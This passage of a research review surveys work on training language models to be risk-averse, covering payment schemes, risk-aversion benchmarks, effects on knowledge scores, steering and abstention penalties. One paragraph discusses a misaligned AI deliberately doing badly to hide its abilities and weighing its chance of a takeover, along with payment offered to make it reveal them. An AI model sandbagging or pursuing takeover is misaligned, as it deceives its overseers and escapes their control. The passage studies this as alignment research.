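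Thornley and MacAskill argue that such AIs can stay useful because an employer can choose how to pay them, much as hedge funds design bonuses to make cautious traders take risks with the fund's money. For example, if R is the employer's profit on a scale from 0 to 1, the employer could pay the AI −100 ln(1 − 0.9R) dollars. The AI would get nothing for no profit, about \$60 for half the maximum profit and about \$230 for the maximum. Its utility from this pay is 0.9R, so it does best by maximising the average profit, and it has the same reason to explore as a risk-neutral agent.

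They suggest a similar rule for training, which ties the AI's pay to its reward so that maximizing average reward also maximizes the AI's expected utility. The task then keeps its ordinary risk-neutral objective. The scheme works only if the AI cares about the pay and expects to receive it.

Paying a misaligned AI might also get it to show abilities it is hiding by deliberately doing badly. If a task with a checkable answer would lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 per cent, an offer of \$1.99 would be enough. But an employer can reward good work only if it can recognise it, and Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that this is difficult in AI safety research. They suggest deferring payment until someone can judge the work, or auditing samples of it.

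Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether this training could damage an AI's beliefs. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, knows that each dollar buys the same number of them, and acts rationally. It will then be risk-neutral about dollars. Training that makes it risk-averse must change its goal, its beliefs about what money can buy, or its rationality. They conjecture that the goal is most likely to change, because an irrational or seriously mistaken AI would do badly elsewhere in training.

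That argument is plausible for large errors but weaker for narrow ones. An AI that wrongly believed nothing useful costs more than a few hundred dollars would make many of the same cautious choices as a risk-averse AI, and most training tasks would never reveal the mistake. A general knowledge test probably wouldn't reveal it either. Researchers could check for it directly by asking the AI what various sums can buy.

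### From \$100 gambles to astronomical stakes

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Its benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, limits training to gambles with prizes of up to \$100, then tests the model on much larger prizes, some many times the world's wealth. The safe option, "Cooperate", offers a better chance of a smaller gain.

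One medium-stakes question, for example, offers a choice between an 86 per cent chance of gaining \$28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining \$890,000, with a loss of \$70,000 otherwise in either case. The second option is worth about \$679,000 on average and the first only about \$14,000. An AI with the target utility function chooses the first because it has the smaller chance of a loss.

The researchers tried several methods on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked calculations of the risk-averse choice. Tie training does the same but includes some questions in which the best options are exactly equal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the risk-averse one more likely than the risk-neutral one. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while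 it runs, without changing its weights.

Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of the astronomical-stakes questions. The rate rose to about 70 per cent with supervised fine-tuning or tie training, 52 per cent with DPO and 39 per cent with steering. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models but consider the behaviour too inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard.

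The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates for the first three methods (65, 67 and 46 per cent). It also reports that learned risk aversion did not significantly hurt performance on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. This is evidence against a large loss of knowledge, though a small loss can easily fall short of statistical significance.

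The experiments do not test whether caution reduces exploration. The researchers chose the gambles and answers in the training data in advance, so the model could not narrow that data by avoiding risks.

### Knowledge scores before and after training

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark but trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character. It includes statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and gives the target utility function. A copy of the model with this description in its prompt acts as the teacher. The student, which does not see the description, writes replies to 960 everyday and professional decision problems, and training makes its replies more like the teacher's. Because the teacher gives feedback on every word, training still uses the good outcomes that the CVaR policy gradient discards.

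The researchers wrote twelve versions of the description and trained a separate student on each. As a control, they trained another student on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral museum. They then gave every student 570 questions from MMLU-Redux and 200 from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In the table below, the figures after training are averages over the twelve students, and the safe choices are averages over medium, high and astronomical stakes:

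| Model | Safe choices (%) | MMLU-Redux (%) | GPQA (%) | GPQA, museum control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 → 49 | 83.9 → 83.6 | 42.0 → 38.6 | 39.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 → 77 | 81.0 → 82.5 | 28.0 → 43.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 → 32 | 88.1 → 87.1 | 46.5 → 48.8 | 48.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 → 69 | 91.0 → 90.5 | 50.5 → 52.5 | 52.0 |

The two Gemma models are the most informative because their behaviour changed most. Gemma-4-31B made safe choices about five times as often as before, while its MMLU-Redux score fell by half a point, or about three questions. Both tests count a refusal or an unreadable answer as wrong, so the stable MMLU-Redux scores suggest that the models did not lose much of this knowledge or become unwilling to use it.

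Gemma-4-12B's GPQA score rose by nearly 16 points after risk-averse training, but training on the museum character raised it almost as much. The model is unlikely to have learned graduate science from either description. It probably already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions, and training may have changed how it gave its answers. Without the museum control, the gain could have looked like evidence that risk aversion improves knowledge. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by about 3 points after either kind of training, so its drop is not good evidence that risk aversion reduces knowledge.

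These results also fit the training method. Dhoot and colleagues trained only an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights, and left the original weights untouched, so switching the adapter off restores the original model. The best descriptions also produced safe choices 85 to 88 per cent of the time when the researchers put them in the prompt, which changes no weights. A language model can therefore behave cautiously without any change to what it has stored.

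Risk-averse training can worsen a model's decisions even when its test scores do not change. On questions where the bolder option was correct, Gemma-4-31B chose it 82 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards. In a separate test with favourable gambles close to the point of indifference, the model's best student answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. It may still have been able to do the arithmetic, since its knowledge scores had barely changed.

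All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards. This could matter for an agent that collects its own data, because exploration usually sacrifices immediate reward for later reward. Dhoot and colleagues did not test the models in such a setting.

### When caution affects predictions

Some language models are risk-averse without being trained to be. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much average value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Qwen3-8B stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at every stake. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 per cent at the lowest stakes, around \$10, and about 15 per cent at \$10 million. The models may have picked up this pattern from human behaviour in their training text or from later training to make them safe and helpful.

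*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. Across 50 models, the study found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increased risk aversion. The effect persisted under prompts meant to counter it and changed the models' economic forecasts.

The effect on forecasts is more worrying for knowledge than the effect on choices, because a cautious investor can turn down a gamble and still estimate its average return correctly. If caution also changes a model's estimates, people who rely on its predictions get different information. The changed forecasts may be no less accurate, and only a comparison with actual outcomes could show whether accuracy fell. The model might also have an accurate estimate but report it too cautiously.

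### Learning new facts under steering

Work on hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts, provides the clearest example of the difference between hiding knowledge and failing to gain it. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, researchers fine-tuned a model on facts it did not know, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6 to 93 per cent. They then tried two kinds of steering to reduce hallucination.

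Both kinds of steering reduced hallucination to its original level. The first kind, applied while the trained model answers questions, substantially lowered the model's accuracy on the new facts and its score on MMLU, the original version of MMLU-Redux. This steering began after the model had learned the facts and did not change its weights, so the model must still have had the knowledge it failed to use. The second kind, applied only during training, lowered accuracy on the new facts only slightly and largely preserved the MMLU score. The small loss suggests that the model had learned the new facts slightly less well.

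This experiment aimed to prevent invented answers, not to make the model risk-averse. But the steering that Zhang and colleagues used also acts while the model runs, so it could in principle hide facts in the same way. Researchers could test whether risk-averse training stops a model from learning by repeating this experiment with a risk-averse model and an ordinary one. MMLU-Redux is unsuitable for this because it tests knowledge the model mostly had before that training.

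### CVaR fine-tuning against toxic text

Reinforcement learning partly recreates the robot's problem, because the model learns from replies it generates itself. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on human judgements scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the model stops giving a certain kind of reply, it also stops getting feedback on it.

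*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early risk-averse version of RLHF, first presented in 2024. The method applies CVaR to the scores to focus training on the worst cases, such as prompts that tend to lead to toxic replies. On the hardest prompts, the resulting model scored higher on average than models trained with ordinary RLHF or the other methods compared. The researchers also tested the method on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

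A higher score on difficult prompts shows that the model avoids bad replies more reliably, but it does not measure the model's world knowledge. Fluent and varied text does not establish that knowledge either, since a model can produce well-written text that is factually wrong. A model that avoids toxic language may still have accurate knowledge of what the toxic words mean.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input, so a user can change the level without retraining. This could help researchers tell whether a risk-averse model has lost knowledge or is withholding it. They could ask the model the same factual questions at a cautious setting and at a neutral one. If it answered correctly only at the neutral setting, it would have been withholding the answers at the cautious one. If it answered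 correctly before fine-tuning but at neither setting afterward, the training probably erased the knowledge.

### Rewards that allow the model to abstain

A designer can also make a model cautious about its own ignorance by penalising wrong answers and letting it say that it does not know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability p gains from answering if p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means

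$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 8, the model should answer only if it is more than 89 per cent sure. With c = 0.25, the threshold is 20 per cent, so even a blind guess among four options is worthwhile. A model that maximises its average score will follow these thresholds without being averse to risk.

Ordinary accuracy is a misleading measure of knowledge when a model can abstain. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After training with a penalty for wrong answers, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Its accuracy has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, but its error rate has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 60 to 80 per cent.

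To find out why 20 correct answers are missing, the tester can make the model answer the 50 questions it skipped. If the model gets about 20 right, it still has the knowledge and was only unwilling to answer. If it gets about 12 right, it is doing no better than chance and has probably lost the knowledge. The tester needs this check because the abstention rate is the same in both cases.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested whether existing models adjust their answers to such penalties without being trained to. The published scores imply penalties of 8 and 4 in the high-risk settings and 0.25 and 0.125 in the low-risk ones. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0. Under the harshest penalty, one model that could answer about half of the GPQA questions correctly scored −3.42 when the prompt did not mention the scoring and −3.33 when the prompt explained it.

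With a penalty of 0.25, explaining the scoring lowered the same model's score from 0.373 to 0.355. The model therefore answered too often when the penalty for errors was high, and seems to have held back too often when it was low. These failures to use knowledge well provide little evidence about what the model would learn or forget if it were trained on the same penalties.

Training on scores that penalise wrong answers could create a version of the hot stove effect. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, and scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering has an average score of −0.2, so training favours abstention. With no penalty, the model would keep answering, and training could reinforce the correct answers until the model gave them reliably.

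Once the model abstains on a question 99 per cent of the time, a batch of eight replies has a 92 per cent chance of containing no answer. Many current algorithms learn by comparing the scores of replies to the same question, so they learn nothing from eight identical scores. The model would then not learn an answer that it otherwise could have. A designer could avoid this by requiring an answer in some training rounds, or by showing the model the correct answer after it abstains.
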